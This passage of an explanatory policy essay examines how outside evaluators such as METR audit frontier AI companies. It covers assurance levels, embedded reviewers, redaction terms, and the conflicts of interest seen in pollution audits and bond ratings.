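| 1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access, and take much of what the company tells them on trust |
| 2 | See more non-public information, look at the company as a whole as well as its models, and rely less on its statements |
| 3 | Get deeper and longer access, so that the findings depend much less on the company's good faith |
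| 4 | Verify continuously, by methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them |

When the proposal appeared, outside evaluations of leading developers were roughly at level 1. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for a treaty between rival states, and it would need tools that nobody has yet, such as a reliable way to establish that a company has no undisclosed training run.

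METR's first review looks like a level 1 audit with some features of level 2. The team saw unredacted drafts and questioned staff, but it couldn't verify several answers. The November assessment is higher on the scale because METR analysed internal data itself.

These levels measure only the strength of the evidence. A level 4 audit could find that a model is extremely dangerous, so a company that advertised "level 3 assurance" as a safety rating would be misusing the scale. Two auditors might also disagree about which level an audit had reached, because the levels are defined with words such as "deeper".

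### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who get longer access to a company usually work inside it. In these embedded assessments, they have access like an employee's and then publish what they find. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. The company admits the comparison isn't perfect. Bank examiners, for example, answer to a government.

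Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

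Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers. It is reviewing the August report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the company can do to the text |
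|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic must approve | Withhold approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | The evaluator | Redact; the evaluator can object in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | The evaluator | Require narrowly defined redactions; METR can object in public |
| OpenAI's four assessors | The assessor | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

The terms for METR are much better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have suppressed. Reaching them also took some bargaining. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

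An assessor may be free to refuse a request to delay publishing a review, but one who hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. A delay of a few weeks can mean that the review appears after a release instead of before it. Even without such a request, METR's November review came out 113 days after the date of the models it covered.

Redaction causes a different problem. The November review had to leave out METR's more detailed estimates of how fast Anthropic was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this by saying that explaining the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He also wrote, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. His argument is serious, because faster competitors would increase the risk that METR is worried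 about. But readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR has less to gain from the answer, and they still can't check the evidence.

The embedded team can't easily get a second opinion either. According to Clubic, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but cuts the six team members off from the colleagues best placed to spot their mistakes.

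Outside raters who share an office and a canteen with the staff they assess, and depend on them for every document, may start to see things as they do. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Its staff told him in 2009 that examiners stationed at banks had become too deferential to the bankers.

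### When the rated party chooses the rater

The best evidence on biased outsiders comes from factory pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law requires heavily polluting plants to have their emissions audited by private firms. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different system on 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 of them to it.

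Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot. When engineers measured again, 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't fully explain the difference.

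The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from random assignment, how much from the central fund and how much from the repeat measurements. An engineer can also go back to a chimney and repeat a reading, but no instrument measures whether an AI system's catastrophic risk is "low". An inflated AI rating would be harder to recognise too, because it wouldn't sit just below a published limit. The incentives are more comparable. An evaluator who depends on the company for the next contract faces the same pressure as a Gujarat auditor, and the vaguer criteria make an inflated rating easier to defend.

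Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because they too are graded judgements of an uncertain future. Until the early 1970s, investors paid the American agencies that rate companies' bonds. Moody's then began charging the companies instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) used the gap between these changes to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

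While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, either because the expected fee was large or because the issuer's credit was weak. The study shows that who pays affects the rating, but it doesn't establish which agency had been more accurate, since a rater paid by investors might have been too strict.

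METR avoids the most obvious form of this conflict because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews. However, Scripps News notes that AI companies have given it access and tokens (credit for using their models), which it also uses in its research and engineering. A reviewer that needs a company's best models for its research could lose access to them by annoying that company. This doesn't show that METR has been lenient with any company, and the May review suggests it has not.

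Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers, as the Gujarat plants did. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in it and not depend on it financially or operationally. Its third evaluator, Accenture, works through its AI business Faculty. In December 2025, Accenture announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to its business customers. The partnership is probably a small part of Accenture's income, so Accenture may meet Anthropic's requirements, but it still has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

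### Grades from the outside

Some outside groups rate companies without being asked. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives each company a letter grade. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or worse. In existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI more capable than people, no company scored above a D.

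The panel works mainly from public information. Companies can also fill in a questionnaire, so the index depends partly on their cooperation, and companies that respond can earn points that the others can't. A low grade may therefore mean bad practice or only secrecy. The institute would say that secrecy deserves a low grade, which is fair if the grade measures accountability but less fair if it measures safety.

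In the same month, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a capability at which it would pause development.

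A grader with only public documents can compare companies well. The grader applies the same criteria to every company, anyone can look up the passage behind a score, and no company can veto the result. METR's reviews offer little comparison between companies because each covers one report by one company.

But the scores measure what companies write down. No reader of Anthropic's published policy could have discovered that its weapons filters were off for 133 million contractor conversations, or that its first answer about training pressure was wrong. A company could raise its score by hiring a better policy writer, or lower it by deleting a vague promise that it still follows, without its engineers changing anything they do.

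Outside raters can be biased too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Its panel may grade fairly, but the institute chose the indicators, and giving every company an A would be awkward for it. Readers should allow for that interest, as they would for a company's interest in raising a C+ to a B.

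### Paying for independence and access

So the graders with the most freedom see the least, because companies set the terms for closer access. Government inspectors with a legal right to enter could have more of both, since they wouldn't need to stay on good terms with the company. They would still need to understand what the documents meant, and few people outside the leading developers do. METR appears on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's, which is a sign of how small the field is. If METR has a blind spot, it will affect METR's assessments of two of the largest developers.

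Outside review also takes a lot of work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork, whereas large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. He still prefers six to none. METR's first review took ten weeks for one report on two models, and developers now release models faster than that.

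Letting scarce reviewers set the question is one way to use them better. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of commenting on the companies' own reports. This prevents a company from leaving an awkward topic out of the report, but the company can still withhold evidence from METR, which is why the private interviews matter.

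A smaller company could use the Gujarat approach without an AI laboratory's budget. The maker of the security agent might pay a fixed fee into a fund run by its customers' trade association, which would choose the reviewer. Suppose the agent's "Low" rating depends on ten factual claims, such as that a person approves every repair, and one of them is false. A reviewer with time to recheck only three claims, chosen at random, has a 30% chance of finding the false one. That chance is low for a single review, but the company doesn't know which three claims the reviewer will pick, so it has a reason to check all ten beforehand.
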